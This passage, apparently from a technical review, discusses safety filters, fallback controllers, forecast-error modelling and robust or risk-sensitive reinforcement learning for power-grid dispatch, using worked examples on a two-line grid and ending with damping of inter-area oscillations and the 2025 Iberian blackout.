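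The increase from 158 to 200 steps is also hard to attribute to the filter, which intervened only once in every four runs of the two-level policy. The outage test did not include that policy without a filter or a controller that never acts. Since every action except idling removes a line, a policy that had mostly learned to idle might have scored just as well. On the larger grid, every variant lasted all 200 steps, and the simple policy had a lower peak loading without the filter than with it. Malik's conclusion that single-level reinforcement learning is insufficient for grid control is therefore based only on the small-grid results.

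The filter also checks only the lines' present loading. In the two-line grid it would accept 150 MW from A, because each line's loading is 0.75. For N-1 security it would have to check $\rho^{\text{sec}}$, the loading after the worst outage.

### Projection onto the secure set

A veto discards the whole action. Projection replaces it with the nearest action that respects the limits. If $\hat p_g$ is the output the policy proposes for plant $g$, the filter solves

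$$\min_{p}\ \sum_g (p_g-\hat p_g)^2$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_g p_g=\sum_i d_i$$

$$\max(p_g^{\min},\,p_{g,t-1}-R_g\Delta t)\ \le\ p_g\ \le\ \min(p_g^{\max},\,p_{g,t-1}+R_g\Delta t)$$

$$|F_\ell|\le r_\ell,\qquad |F_k+L_{k\ell}F_\ell|\le r_k^{C}\quad\text{for every line } k \text{ and outage } \ell\neq k$$

Correcting a proposed action is a quadratic programme with a sum-of-squares objective and linear constraints, so a solver reliably finds the single best answer. The constraints are the same as in security-constrained dispatch, but the objective is to minimise distance from the proposal instead of cost.

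Suppose there is no wind in the two-line grid and the policy proposes 150 MW from A and 0 from B. Balance requires $p_B = 150 - p_A$, so the objective is

$$(p_A-150)^2+(150-p_A)^2 = 2\,(150-p_A)^2$$

This shrinks as $p_A$ approaches 150, but the outage constraint limits $p_A$ to 100. The filter therefore executes 100 MW from A and 50 MW from B, provided that B was already running at 30 MW or more and can reach 50 MW within the step. If the policy proposes 90 MW from A and 60 MW from B, the filter changes nothing because that dispatch is secure, even though it costs 400 dollars an hour more than the secure optimum.

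The nearest secure dispatch is also the cheapest here only because there is a single way to relieve the lines. If a generator C costing $45 per MWh is added at bus B, minimising squared distance splits the 50 MW correction evenly between generators B and C, for a total cost of $4,625 an hour. Using C alone would cost $4,250. Weighting each plant's deviation by its cost reduces the difference. Minimising cost instead of distance eliminates it, but the filter then solves the operator's own optimisation problem and the proposal no longer affects the result.

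Outage constraints make the programme large, but the filter does not need to include all of them. *Towards Stochastic (N-1)-Secure Redispatch* (2025) ranks outages by severity and adds the constraints for the worst ones first. Krame Kadurha and colleagues make the linear flow model more accurate by starting from the measured flows and using the distribution factors only for the change caused by redispatch. Their programme covers only announced outages, and its limits are soft. The penalty is 5 points for each megawatt above a post-outage limit and 50 for each megawatt of wind or solar power curtailed. The programme therefore leaves a post-outage limit violated unless curtailing one megawatt removes more than 10 MW of excess.

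If a projection puts a line exactly at its limit, the real flow will exceed that limit whenever the flow model underestimates it. *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (Shamseldein, 2026) compared the linear model with full alternating-current power flow on a 140-bus grid. In 95 per cent of 200 random dispatches, the largest error on any line was at most 6.64 MW, and the paper recommends a margin of 10.24 MW. In the two-line grid, a 10 MW margin would limit A to 90 MW and cost 400 dollars an hour.

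### Barrier functions

Projection does nothing until the proposal crosses a limit. A barrier function also restricts how fast the grid may approach one. It is a function $h$ of the grid's state that is positive inside the limits and zero on them. The filter permits only actions for which

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ \ge\ -\gamma\,h$$

with $\gamma>0$, so the permitted speed of approach falls to zero at the limit, and a grid that starts inside it stays inside. For the two-line grid, take $h = 100 - p_A$ and let each step use up at most half of the remaining margin. From 60 MW, A may then rise to 80, 90 and 95 MW in successive steps, which leaves B time to ramp.

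Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026), in *Power System CBFs*, build such a filter for frequency and voltage. It solves a quadratic programme that stays close to the existing controller's command, and its constraints have slack, meaning that it may break one at a price:

$$\min_{u,\,\xi\ge 0}\ \lVert u-u_{\text{nom}}\rVert^2+\kappa\lVert\xi\rVert^2$$

Here $u_{\text{nom}}$ is the original command, $\xi$ is the amount by which the action breaks the constraints, and $\kappa$ is the penalty weight on $\xi$. This slack ensures that the solver always returns an answer, but it allows a small violation even when a secure action exists. If the two-line filter had to raise B from a proposed 0 to 50 MW with $\kappa=10$, the formula would give 50/1.1, or 45.5 MW, and A would run 4.5 MW above its secure limit. With $\kappa=1000$, the excess would be 0.05 MW.

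Albustami and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the system can exceed a limit while the command stays fixed between two decisions. The bound is proportional to the interval between decisions, so it is 300 times larger for a five-minute dispatch than for a controller that acts every second. Barrier functions therefore suit fast local controllers better than dispatch.

The feasibility test checks whether the strongest correction the equipment allows would satisfy the constraint. If it would not, no filter can enforce the constraint, and the slack measures the shortfall.

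### When no secure action is left

In the earlier example, wind supplies 50 MW at bus B, A delivers 100 MW and B's generator is at zero. Every filter described so far accepts this dispatch. If the wind then vanishes within one interval, demand is still 150 MW, but A may deliver only 100 MW and B's generator can reach only 20 MW, which leaves 30 MW without a secure source. The projection has no solution. Either A delivers 130 MW, which would overload the surviving line by 30 per cent if the other failed, or the operator disconnects 30 MW of customers. The mistake happened one step earlier, when the filter accepted a dispatch that left no secure response to the loss of wind.

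Control engineers call the missing property recursive feasibility. A filter has this property if finding a secure action at one step guarantees that it can find another at the next, for every change in wind, demand and equipment on an agreed list. To guarantee this, the filter must keep the grid within a smaller set of states. From every state in this set, some action must respect the limits and keep the grid in the set, whichever listed change occurs. If the wind at B can vanish in one step, B's generator must always run at 30 MW or more, because it could not otherwise reach 50 MW in time. Adding this constraint changes the proposed output from 100 MW at A and 0 MW at B to 70 MW and 30 MW, assuming that A can ramp quickly. The cost rises from $2,000 to $3,200 an hour.

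A slower drop in wind power requires less reserve but a longer look-ahead. In the earlier example, wind power fell by 25 MW in each of two steps, and B could cover the loss only if it was already running at 10 MW. The table also includes a filter that looks only one step ahead.

| Steps the filter looks ahead | Output of B while wind supplies 50 MW | Extra cost (dollars per hour) | Shortfall after one step | Shortfall after two steps |
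|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 MW | 0 | 5 MW | 10 MW |
| 1 | 5 MW | 200 | 0 | 5 MW |
| 2 | 10 MW | 400 | 0 | 0 |

A filter that looks one step ahead handles the first drop but has no safe action left at the second. A finite look-ahead is enough if the plan ends in a state from which a simple rule can continue safely, such as B at 50 MW, where the system would stay safe even if all wind were lost.

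A battery could hold the reserve instead. If wind output suddenly drops to zero, B's generator reaches 20, 40 and then 50 MW, so the battery must supply 30 MW for five minutes and 10 MW for the next five. That takes 30 MW of power but only 3.3 MWh of energy. The filter then needs a minimum state of charge among its constraints, and a policy that slowly drains the battery would reach that limit well before the reserve was gone. Without the limit, a filter that checks one step ahead would accept every step of a slow drain that empties the battery after 200 hours.

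The amount of reserve depends on which deviations it must cover. *Conformal Margins for Electrical Transmission Capacity Under Fixed Balancing Policies* (2026) uses past forecast errors to calibrate their size. A quadratic programme then finds the smallest balanced redispatch that leaves enough room on the lines, and enough spare generation for the automatic balancing control, to cover deviations of that size. The resulting dispatch is secure with a chosen probability, but not against every possible deviation.

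The competition controller of Krame Kadurha and colleagues provides the clearest evidence that dispatch can become infeasible. In their simulator, a run ends in "infeasible redispatch" when no setting satisfies the output limits, ramp limits and power balance together. They tested several versions of the controller on the same 764 week-long scenarios.

| Controller | Scenarios completed | Ended in infeasible redispatch |
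|---|---|---|
| Never acts | 152 | 0 |
| Published dispatch optimiser alone | 70 | 485 |
| Full controller, which simulates the optimiser's proposals before using them | 706 | 7 |
| Full controller without the eight-step check | 688 | 11 |
| Full controller without the rule that preserves downward room | 697 | 13 |

The optimiser alone did worse than never acting, since it kept redispatching plants into positions they couldn't leave in time. The full controller also differs from it in many ways besides simulation, so the improvement can't all be attributed to simulation. Peak line loading was no higher in the runs that failed, so it gave no warning. The plants' combined room to reduce output did differ, with a median at the end of a run of 79 MW in infeasible runs and 151 MW in completed ones. A rule that preserves this room seemed to help, but the difference could be chance. Checking an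 overloaded grid eight steps ahead instead of two had a clearer benefit. None of these simulations includes unannounced line failures, which N-1 security is meant to guard against.

### Handing over to a fallback

When a filter rejects an action and can't correct it, something else has to choose. Shamseldein's design hands over to a conventional controller. It works on a faster timescale than dispatch, setting the outputs of 48 generators every 0.1 seconds in a simulated model of the grid in north-eastern North America. A neural network trained on records of a conventional controller proposes the changes, and two checks follow:

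1. A linear model predicts the line flows in about 2 milliseconds and compares them with emergency ratings. This stage also limits ramps and checks voltages.
2. A model that treats the whole grid as one rotating machine predicts the frequency for the next second. The program rejects the action if frequency would fall to 59.4 Hz, where automatic disconnection of customers starts, or change faster than 0.5 Hz per second.

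If either check fails, the conventional controller acts instead. In the main test this happened in 0.78 per cent of steps.

That figure applies only to the grid the network was trained for, in which wind farms had replaced 14 large generators. On the original grid, whose rotating machines resist frequency changes more strongly, the checks rejected 99.9 per cent of proposals. They also rejected the proposals of a separately retrained network in 95 to 100 per cent of steps. In these cases the conventional controller was running the grid as the fallback, so the results are weak evidence about the learned policy.

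Shamseldein argues that the fallback limits the worst case to current industry performance. This holds only if the conventional controller can handle the state of the grid when it takes over, and the program does not check that controller's action. The tests were unlikely to reveal a problem with the fallback, because the simulator enforces the power balance at every step and so keeps frequency near 60 Hz under any controller. They provide even less evidence about N-1 security. Of 20 simulated line failures, 19 produced no power-flow solution, which Shamseldein attributes to the solver and the test model. The single-machine model also can't show oscillations between regions.

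A learned fallback can adapt to the action it replaces. In *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance*, Hussain, Farrokhabadi and Zareipour (2026) train two sets of policies and a classifier. The first set proposes actions aimed at performance. The second set, the recourse policies, takes the state and the proposed action and produces a safer alternative. The program executes the proposed action if the classifier gives it a positive score, and otherwise executes the recourse action. The system controls three power-electronic devices on a 123-bus distribution network every three minutes, with limits on voltage.

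With Hussain and colleagues' method, voltages left their permitted band in about two of 3,840 decisions (0.05 per cent) over eight test days, by at most 0.4 per cent of nominal voltage. A score combining the size and frequency of violations was 0.006 for their method and 0.076 for the best constrained-training method in the comparison.

If the classifier approves every action that the program executes, the probability of a violation is provably no higher than the classifier's average training loss on those actions. This is because each violation is then a classification error, which adds at least 1 to the total loss. However, the program never checks the recourse action, and the proof assumes that the classifier would approve it. The loss also has to come from conditions like those in use, so new weather or a changed network can invalidate the bound.

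Hussain and colleagues also claim that only a small share of unsafe executed actions can have a high safety score, but their mathematics is wrong. Markov's inequality, which they use, limits how often an action is both unsafe and highly scored, not the share of unsafe actions that are highly scored. Under their own assumption, every unsafe executed action has a score of at least zero, so the share with such a score is 100 per cent, however small the loss.

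A human operator can find options that a filter lacks, such as calling on a neighbouring grid, but needs time to do so. If the alarm sounds after the wind has gone, the operator already faces the 30 MW shortage. An alarm set to sound when B's output drops below 30 MW would give warning while there was still wind and at least one secure action.

### How a filter changes what the policy learns

A policy trained without a filter may meet unfamiliar corrections when it is run with one. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a study of robots, therefore uses the same filter in training and operation, and trains policies to avoid needless overrides. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training in a filtered environment need not reduce the best achievable performance, despite the worry that filtering harms learning, for instance because the policy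 keeps triggering the filter and its actions oscillate. The proof relies on a filter that keeps the system in its safe set, which the one-step filter in the wind-drop example doesn't do.

Filtering doesn't prevent all failures early in training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter* (2025), a look-ahead filter for a drifting vehicle made large corrections in the early runs, but those runs still ended early because errors built up. The corrections became smaller as the policy improved.

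*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that a policy can come to depend on its filter. In the two-line grid without wind, the filter turns every proposal from 100 to 150 MW for A into 100 MW, so all of them earn the same reward. Training therefore doesn't favor the secure proposal of 100 MW, and if the filter fails, the grid may receive 150 MW from A. Subtracting a small penalty from the reward for each megawatt of correction makes the 100 MW proposal earn the most of these. Any positive penalty works because the filter has already removed the saving from an insecure proposal, whereas the penalty for insecure dispatch must exceed the 40-dollar price difference. Algorithms such as PPO must also learn from the action the policy proposed, not the corrected one, because the update depends on how likely the policy was to choose that action.

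A policy that has learned to avoid corrections can cost more to run when limits change. Suppose cold weather raises the lines' emergency ratings to 120 MW. If a policy still proposes 150 MW, the filter reduces it to 120 MW, the new optimum. If a policy has learned to propose exactly 100 MW, the filter leaves the proposal unchanged, and dispatch costs 800 dollars an hour more than necessary. Including the current ratings in the policy's observations lets it adjust.

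The number of corrections is a useful measure of how well the policy fits the filter. In Malik's outage test, the single-level policy triggered a veto about once every seven steps. A policy that needs correcting that often contributes little. But a low count is not very informative if the filter checks only present line loading.

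## Forecast errors and conditions not seen in training

A filter can account only for the changes on its list, and a policy learns only from the conditions in its training. In the two-line grid the list was short because the only uncertainty was the wind at bus B. On a real grid, forecasts of wind, solar output and demand all have errors, and their size depends on the lead time, the distance between plants and the weather.

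### How errors grow with lead time

Small errors in the description of today's atmosphere grow until the forecast is no better than a guess based on the usual weather for the season. *Multi-Day Stochastic Dispatch for Power Systems With Long-Duration Storage* (2026) models this growth as logistic. In its simplest form, the curve is

$$e(\tau)=\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1}{e_0}-1\right)\mathrm{e}^{-a\tau}}$$

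where $e$ is the error as a share of the error of a seasonal guess, $\tau$ is the lead time in days, $e_0$ is the initial error and $a$ is the growth rate. Suppose that a forecast starts at 10 per cent and reaches 95 per cent after 14 days. It is then at 14 per cent after one day and at 50 per cent after six, which limits how well any policy can plan its stored energy a week ahead.

Solar forecast errors grow early and then level off. In *Robustness of Deep Learning Models for PV Power Forecasting* (2026), most of the growth came in the first four to eight hours. In the humid continental climate zone, where clouds change often, the relative error averaged 26 to 31 per cent at 24 hours. *Two-Stage Photovoltaic Forecasting* (2026) found that sunlight forecast errors were not much larger on the second day than on the first. A simulator whose solar errors grow steadily with lead time would therefore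 make the next few hours look too predictable compared with the next day.

Wind forecasts can be wrong by hundreds of megawatts even an hour ahead. When Australia's wind farms set a production record on 26 May 2025, the forecast from about an hour earlier was 335 MW (3.7 per cent) too high, according to WattClarity's *Was Monday evening’s new record wind production well forecast in advance?* (2025).

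The forecast error that matters for dispatch is the one at the lead time of the slowest useful correction, and people disagree about how long that lead time is. Mago (2025), in *Recommendation regarding 2026 ERCOT Methodologies for Determining Minimum Ancillary Service Requirement*, proposed sizing two of the Texas reserves from plant failures and net-load errors six hours and 30 minutes ahead. The market's independent monitor preferred three hours and estimated that the longer horizon adds 1.2 GW of reserves. ERCOT replied that a shorter horizon would probably force it to order more plants to start outside the market.

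### How errors add up

In simulations by the Belgian grid operator, forecast errors at different wind farms cancelled only slightly. Elia's *MOGII System integration study* (2020) put the standard deviation of the day-ahead error at 13.4 per cent of capacity for an 877 MW offshore fleet and about 11.5 per cent for a more widely spread 4,400 MW fleet. Five equal blocks of wind farms with independent errors would have reduced it to 6 per cent. The reduction to 11.5 per cent corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.67 between the blocks.

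Errors in different quantities also add up. ERCOT rates potential forecast errors two days ahead. For the peak hours of 10 September 2026, its *Forecast Variability Report* (2026) rated the risk of underestimating demand as low and the risks of overestimating wind and solar as medium (1,500 to 3,000 MW each), but the net-load risk as high (more than 4,000 MW).

### Fast ramps

Meng, Smet and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Prediction of Wind Power Ramping Events*, counted sudden changes in the output of Belgium's 2,262 MW of offshore wind farms. The table gives the number of days in 2022 and 2023 with at least one drop of each size. It excludes days with wind above 20 metres per second, about 14 per cent of the total.

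| Drop, as a share of capacity | In megawatts | Days with such a drop within 15 minutes (2022, 2023) | Days with such a drop within an hour (2022, 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 226 | 105, 110 | 225, 240 |
| 30% | 679 | 7, 7 | 44, 56 |
| 50% | 1,131 | 1, 1 | 12, 13 |

Storms are worse, because turbines shut down to protect themselves. Nearly half the capacity can disappear or return within 30 minutes.

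The wind drops in the two-line examples are steeper than this. Losing half of 50 MW over 30 minutes means losing about 4 MW per step, which generator B can easily follow. A loss of 25 MW in five minutes is more plausible for a single wind farm than for a fleet, since Elia found that spreading out the sites reduces five-minute ramps more than hourly ones. The shortage in the examples can still arise on a large grid if its flexible plants are small or slow compared with its wind fleet.

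Forecasts often predict a ramp but get its time wrong. Meng and colleagues found that forecasts scored very low when they had to match a ramp's hour and size exactly, and much better when allowed an error of one hour in timing and 20 per cent in size. In a forecast from 6 March 2023, one model predicted a drop of 35.4 per cent of capacity two hours later than the actual drop of 35.6 per cent. No model predicted the drop of 36.1 per cent that came three and a half hours before that. A policy with five-minute steps would make 24 decisions during a two-hour timing error.

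### Four different problems

Researchers often call a policy "robust to uncertainty" without saying which kind of uncertainty they mean. At least four problems can make a good policy fail, and each needs its own remedy.

| Problem | Example in the two-line grid | What addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation that training included | The wind drops by 25 MW, as it did in many training episodes | Training on many scenarios |
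| Wrong inputs | The policy reads a demand of 145 MW when the true demand is 150 MW | Correcting the data with measurements; training on disturbed inputs |
| Rare events | A storm shuts down all the wind at once | Adding such events to training; objectives that give the worst outcomes more weight |
| Lasting change | A new wind farm opens next to generator A | Retraining on the changed network; a runtime filter with an updated model |

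Distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in use and those in training, covers all of these except random variation.

### Random variation and where the scenarios come from

To prepare a policy for ordinary variation, the training program starts each episode with a different day or a new random draw of weather and demand, and averages the updates over these episodes. This works better when the scenarios closely resemble real weather, but many studies generate them with simple formulas.

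Hu and colleagues simulate twelve wind and solar plants whose output varies around half of capacity. At each five-minute step, 97 per cent of a plant's previous deviation remains, and two random changes are added: one shared by all plants, with a standard deviation of 2 per cent, and one specific to the plant, with a standard deviation of 2.5 per cent. If these changes are normally distributed, the fleet's output changes over an hour with a standard deviation of about 7 per cent of capacity, close to the 8.7 per cent that Elia measured for Belgium's offshore wind farms.

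Large hourly drops in output are far more common in Elia's measurements than in the simulation by Hu and colleagues. The worst 0.1 per cent of measured hourly changes were drops of at least 49.5 per cent of capacity, whereas a normal distribution with the same standard deviation would put that threshold at 27 per cent. In the simulation, a drop of 50 per cent would be more than seven standard deviations from the average and would practically never happen. The simulated fleet's output also stays almost entirely between a quarter and three quarters of capacity, so a policy's training never includes a windless day, when stored energy matters most.

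Scaling demand is another common test. Papadopoulos and colleagues generate random demand on a nine-bus grid, and the *PowerZooJax* stress test raises every demand by 15 per cent. Uniform scaling increases power flows but doesn't change when demand peaks or where it is located. It also doesn't test how a policy handles a cold, calm evening when many wind farms produce less than forecast at the same time.

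Historical records preserve such combinations. In a method presented at the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), an operator takes 168-hour sequences of past errors in demand, wind and solar forecasts and scales them to the uncertainty of the current forecast to produce many possible versions of the coming week. *Multi-Day Stochastic Dispatch for Power Systems With Long-Duration Storage* draws the errors for all zones from the same historical year, which preserves the correlation between zones. A policy could train on scenarios from either method, as long as it also receives the forecast that was available at the time, not only the weather that followed.

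### Wrong inputs

Wrong inputs can also affect operators' own software. ERCOT's *Discrepancy from 2026 Ancillary Services Methodology* (2026) reports that the operator's reserve model made net load look more certain than it was, because it processed and aligned forecast errors incorrectly and because of problems in the optimisation. The corrected model would have required, on average, about 3,700 MW more of two reserve products in every hour. ERCOT reported no reliability problems from the shortfall, partly because the market had supplied more spare capacity than expected.

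Hu and colleagues tested how errors in demand data affected their five PPO policies. They trained the policies on exact demand, then ran each one, without further training, on three kinds of demand data. Demand was the only uncertain input. The policies received exact values for current wind and solar output, line loadings and state of charge.

The first kind of data was an uncorrected forecast and the third was the true demand. The second came from a filter that corrects the forecast with measurements, which is unrelated to the runtime filters that check actions. It keeps 50 guesses of every load and repeats three operations at each step:

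1. It moves each guess by the change in the forecast since the last step and adds a little random noise.
2. It compares the guesses with a noisy measurement of each load, with noise of roughly 10 per cent of the load's nominal value, and shifts them towards values that would explain it.
3. It passes the average of the guesses to the policy.

The policies ran first in five scenarios with the same variation in demand as in training, then in ten scenarios in which demand deviated 1.4 times as far from the forecast. The return is the total reward over a run of up to 3,000 steps.

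| Demand data given to the policy | Average error per substation, normal variation | Return, normal variation | Return, amplified variation | Completed runs, amplified variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected forecast | 5.2 MW | 2,769 | 2,473 | 45 of 50 |
| Filtered estimate | 3.9 MW | 2,859 | 2,751 | 48 of 50 |
| True demand | 0 | 2,913 | 2,809 | 49 of 50 |

Under normal variation, the wrong demand data reduced the policies' return by about 5 per cent and ended no run early. With the same data, runs under the rule that only matches generation to net load lasted 679 steps on average, about a third as long as with true demand. The trained policies were less sensitive, probably because their reward includes the state of charge. If a wrong forecast drains the store, the policy still receives the true level as input and can refill it.

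The amplified test mixes two of the four problems, but their effects can be roughly separated. In the scenarios common to both tests, the return fell by 5.2 per cent even with true demand, either because the swings were larger than those in training or simply because conditions were harder. Retraining a policy on the larger swings would have helped to tell these explanations apart. With the uncorrected forecast, the return fell by 9.6 per cent, so wrong data accounts for the remaining 4.4 points. With the filter, it fell by 5.2 per cent, so the filter offset nearly all of the additional loss.

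The differences in completed runs are weak evidence, because five policies shared the same ten scenarios. The difference in return is stronger evidence, since the filter did better than the forecast in nine of the ten scenarios. However, the comparison favors the filter. ERCOT's dispatch cycle already starts from live measurements, so an uncorrected forecast is a poorer input than a control room would use. The test also provides no evidence about errors in wind and solar data.

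### Training against the worst input

Adversarial training prepares a policy for wrong inputs by making them as harmful as possible. During training, a second program changes the policy's observations within a fixed bound to reduce its reward, and the policy learns to do well anyway:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{|\delta_t|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r\bigl(s_t,\pi(s_t+\delta_t)\bigr)\right]$$

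Here $\delta_t$ is the change to the observation and $\varepsilon$ is its largest permitted size. Hussain and colleagues describe this as one of two main approaches to robust reinforcement learning for power grids. The other uses probabilistic forecasts to set the range of uncertainty.

Suppose the adversary can change the demand reading in the two-line grid by 5 MW and there is no wind. Given a reading of 145 MW, an ordinary policy sets B to 45 MW. If the true demand is 150 MW, A has to deliver 105 MW, which is above its secure limit. A policy trained against this adversary learns to run B 5 MW higher at every reading. This adds 200 dollars an hour to the cost, even when the reading is correct.

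On a larger grid, the cost of protection depends on how much the adversary is allowed to change. An adversary that can shift each of 37 loads by 3 MW can shift them all in the same direction and hide 111 MW of demand. If the 37 errors were independent, each with a standard deviation of 3 MW, their total would have a standard deviation of about 18 MW. Real errors can be closer to the adversary's case because one weather system can affect many loads. A sensible bound therefore limits the total error as well as the error in each input, and it should be based on records of past errors.

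### Rare events

Standard training maximises average reward, which rare events hardly affect. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, a PPO policy lasted an average of 164 of 200 steps on a 14-bus grid without disturbances, but only 50 after a forced line outage.

A policy can neglect a danger that it has met in training. Suppose wind supplies 50 MW in the two-line grid. In 2 per cent of hours, it drops by 25 MW in each of two steps. If B is at zero, the operator has to disconnect 5 MW and then 10 MW of customers to keep the grid secure. This comes to 1.25 MWh, which costs 10,000 dollars at 8,000 dollars per MWh. Running B at 10 MW beforehand avoids the disconnections and costs 400 dollars an hour. The table omits the extra fuel cost after the drop.

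| Output of B before the drop | Cost in an hour without a drop | Cost in an hour with a drop | Average cost | Average of the worst 5% of hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 MW | $2,000 | $12,000 | $2,200 | $6,000 |
| 10 MW | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |

The policy with the lowest average cost takes no precaution. The last column is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at the 95 per cent level, the average cost of the worst 5 per cent of hours. With B at zero, the drops make up two fifths of these hours, so the CVaR is 0.4 × 12,000 + 0.6 × 2,000 = 6,000 dollars. A policy trained to minimise CVaR runs B at 10 MW.

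Zhang, Zhao and Guo, in *Risk-Aware Power System Real-Time Economic Dispatch via Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, presented in 2026, use a gentler alternative called the Wang risk measure. It counts every outcome but gives bad ones more weight. The worst share $u$ of outcomes receives the weight

$$\psi_\beta(u)=\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(u)+\beta\bigr)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\beta$ sets the degree of risk aversion. At $\beta=0$ the result is the plain average. At $\beta=0.75$, the worst 5 per cent of outcomes count for 18.5 per cent, and the 2 per cent of hours with a wind drop count for 9.6 per cent. The weighted cost of leaving B at zero is then about 2,960 dollars, so the precaution pays. Training with drops in 9.6 per cent of hours and an ordinary average would have the same effect.

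Applying these weights requires estimates of the whole range of outcomes. Zhang and colleagues replaced the single number that each TD3 critic estimates with 32 quantiles, the values below which given shares of the outcomes fall. They tested this on a modified 33-bus distribution network with one gas turbine, four wind turbines and two batteries. Each episode lasted up to 50 hours in 15-minute steps and used historical wind and demand data. The policy also received forecasts for the next step. A projection kept its actions within the limits of the devices, and the reward penalised voltage violations.

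The researchers compared TD3 and SAC with versions of their method at $\beta$ values of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.95 in 2,000 test episodes. They present the results in charts without giving numerical averages. Even the risk-neutral version did better than TD3 and SAC, and risk aversion improved the worst outcomes. Average performance was better at $\beta=0.75$ than at 0.5. The most risk-averse version earned the highest reward in training but did worse in the test, which the researchers interpret as overfitting to the worst training episodes.

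It is odd that more risk aversion improved the average, because a risk-neutral policy maximises the average and would have the best one if training worked perfectly. The improvement therefore probably comes from easier training as well as from better preparation for bad outcomes. The paper doesn't state whether the test days were absent from training. Its reward has no term for overloaded lines, so the result covers cost and voltage on a small network, not N-1 security. A search by Hussain and colleagues found only three studies of this kind of reinforcement learning in power systems, one on dispatch and two on microgrids.

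Risk-sensitive training can only reweight what the scenarios contain. If the wind never drops in training, the worst 5 per cent of hours cost the same as the rest, and minimising CVaR leads to no precaution. Even when the scenarios include a rare event, one that occurs once in a thousand episodes has almost no influence on the lowest of the 32 quantiles. Elia found that a storm would shut down the whole planned 4,400 MW fleet in only six or seven of 37 simulated years, so a one-year training record would have less than a one-in-five chance of including such a shutdown. Planners have to add such storms to the scenarios deliberately, and can then use risk-sensitive training to determine how much reserve they justify.

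### When the grid itself changes

A new power plant or line changes the right response to familiar conditions. Suppose a policy for the two-line grid receives the total wind output and has learned to set B to 50 MW minus the wind. This is the cheapest secure choice while all the wind is at bus B. A new 40 MW wind farm then opens next to generator A. When it runs at full output with no wind at B, the policy receives a total of 40 MW and sets B to 10 MW. The other 140 MW has to cross the two lines, which can securely carry only 100 MW. The data are correct and the weather is ordinary, so neither better measurements nor more weight on the worst outcomes of the old grid would have helped. The policy has to be trained on scenarios that include the new farm so that it learns where the wind is.

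Growth in capacity can also make old training data obsolete. Based on Elia's figures, the standard deviation of Belgium's day-ahead offshore wind forecast error would rise from about 118 MW with the 2018 fleet to about 500 MW with 4,400 MW of capacity, although it would fall as a share of capacity. Elia expects the larger fleet's output to change by more than 2,000 MW, over twice the total 2018 capacity, within an hour about seven times a year, even without storms.

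Grid operators usually know about new plants and lines long in advance, so they can retrain a policy before the change. They know less about gradual changes, such as the spread of rooftop solar panels or a rise in demand, but could detect some of these changes by comparing recent forecast errors with those in the training scenarios. Until the policy is retrained, a runtime filter with an updated network model can still block overloads, but it may reject most of the policy's proposals, as happened when Shamseldein ran a learned controller on a grid with different generators.

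## Oscillations, voltage and frequency

Updating a filter's network model keeps its flow calculations correct, but those calculations only compare steady states. Between steady states, generators swing against each other, voltages move and protection equipment reacts within seconds, long before the next dispatch decision. The outcome depends on the operating point (the outputs, voltages and flows that the dispatch has set), so a dispatch that respects every line limit can still be unsafe.

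### How the operating point sets the damping

Generators on an alternating-current grid behave somewhat like weights joined by springs. After a disturbance their speeds oscillate, and power swings back and forth over the lines between them. For small swings, engineers use a linear approximation of the grid's equations around the operating point:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\Delta x = A\,\Delta x$$

Here $\Delta x$ collects the deviations of rotor angles, speeds and control signals from their resting values. The matrix $A$ depends on the operating point, so every new dispatch produces a new $A$. Each pair of its eigenvalues $\sigma \pm j\omega$ describes one oscillation, called a mode. The imaginary part $\omega$ gives the speed of the swing, and the amplitude changes over time as $e^{\sigma t}$. The damping ratio combines the two:

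$$\zeta=\frac{-\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\omega^2}}$$

A mode whose eigenvalue has a real part of −0.3 per second and a frequency of 4 radians per second has a damping ratio of $\zeta = 0.3/\sqrt{0.09+16} \approx 0.075$, or 7.5 per cent. One swing takes 1.57 seconds, each swing is 62 per cent as large as the one before, and after ten seconds only 5 per cent of the disturbance remains. With a real part of −0.03, the damping ratio is 0.75 per cent and the same decay takes 100 seconds. With a positive real part, the swings grow until something disconnects. A grid has many modes, and the least-damped one determines its stability margin.

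*Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (Venkatasubramanian, Menuka and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the dispatch matters on a standard four-generator test grid, in which one area sends power to another over parallel lines.

| Power sent between the areas, with two lines | Damping with two lines | Damping with four lines |
|---|---|---|
| 85 MW | 4.9% | 5.3% |
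| 400 MW | 4.4% | 6.5% |
| 517 MW | 2.4% | 6.2% |

With two lines, raising the transfer from 400 to 517 MW cuts the damping almost in half. Adding two more lines raises the damping by 0.4 percentage points at the lowest transfer and 3.8 at the highest, so the benefit of a switching action also depends on the dispatch.

Outages can have a stronger effect. The same researchers used a model of the western North American grid that reproduces its blackout of August 1996. Opening either of two of the three lines between Oregon and California lowered the damping from 4.8 per cent to about 2 per cent, and opening the third lowered it to −4.1 per cent. In the blackout, oscillations on these lines grew from about 25 to 1,600 MW in some 70 seconds. If the growth was steady, it was about 6 per cent a second, which at 0.25 Hz means a damping ratio near −4 per cent. An N-1 check of line loadings can't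 detect this kind of instability.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, operators in Spain reconnected lines to stop an oscillation, which contributed to a different kind of blackout from the one in 1996, when operators lost lines. Continental Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12:33. A panel of 49 experts investigated the event for ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, and published its *Expert Panel Final Report* in March 2026. According to the report, this was the most severe European blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage. The panel found no single root cause.

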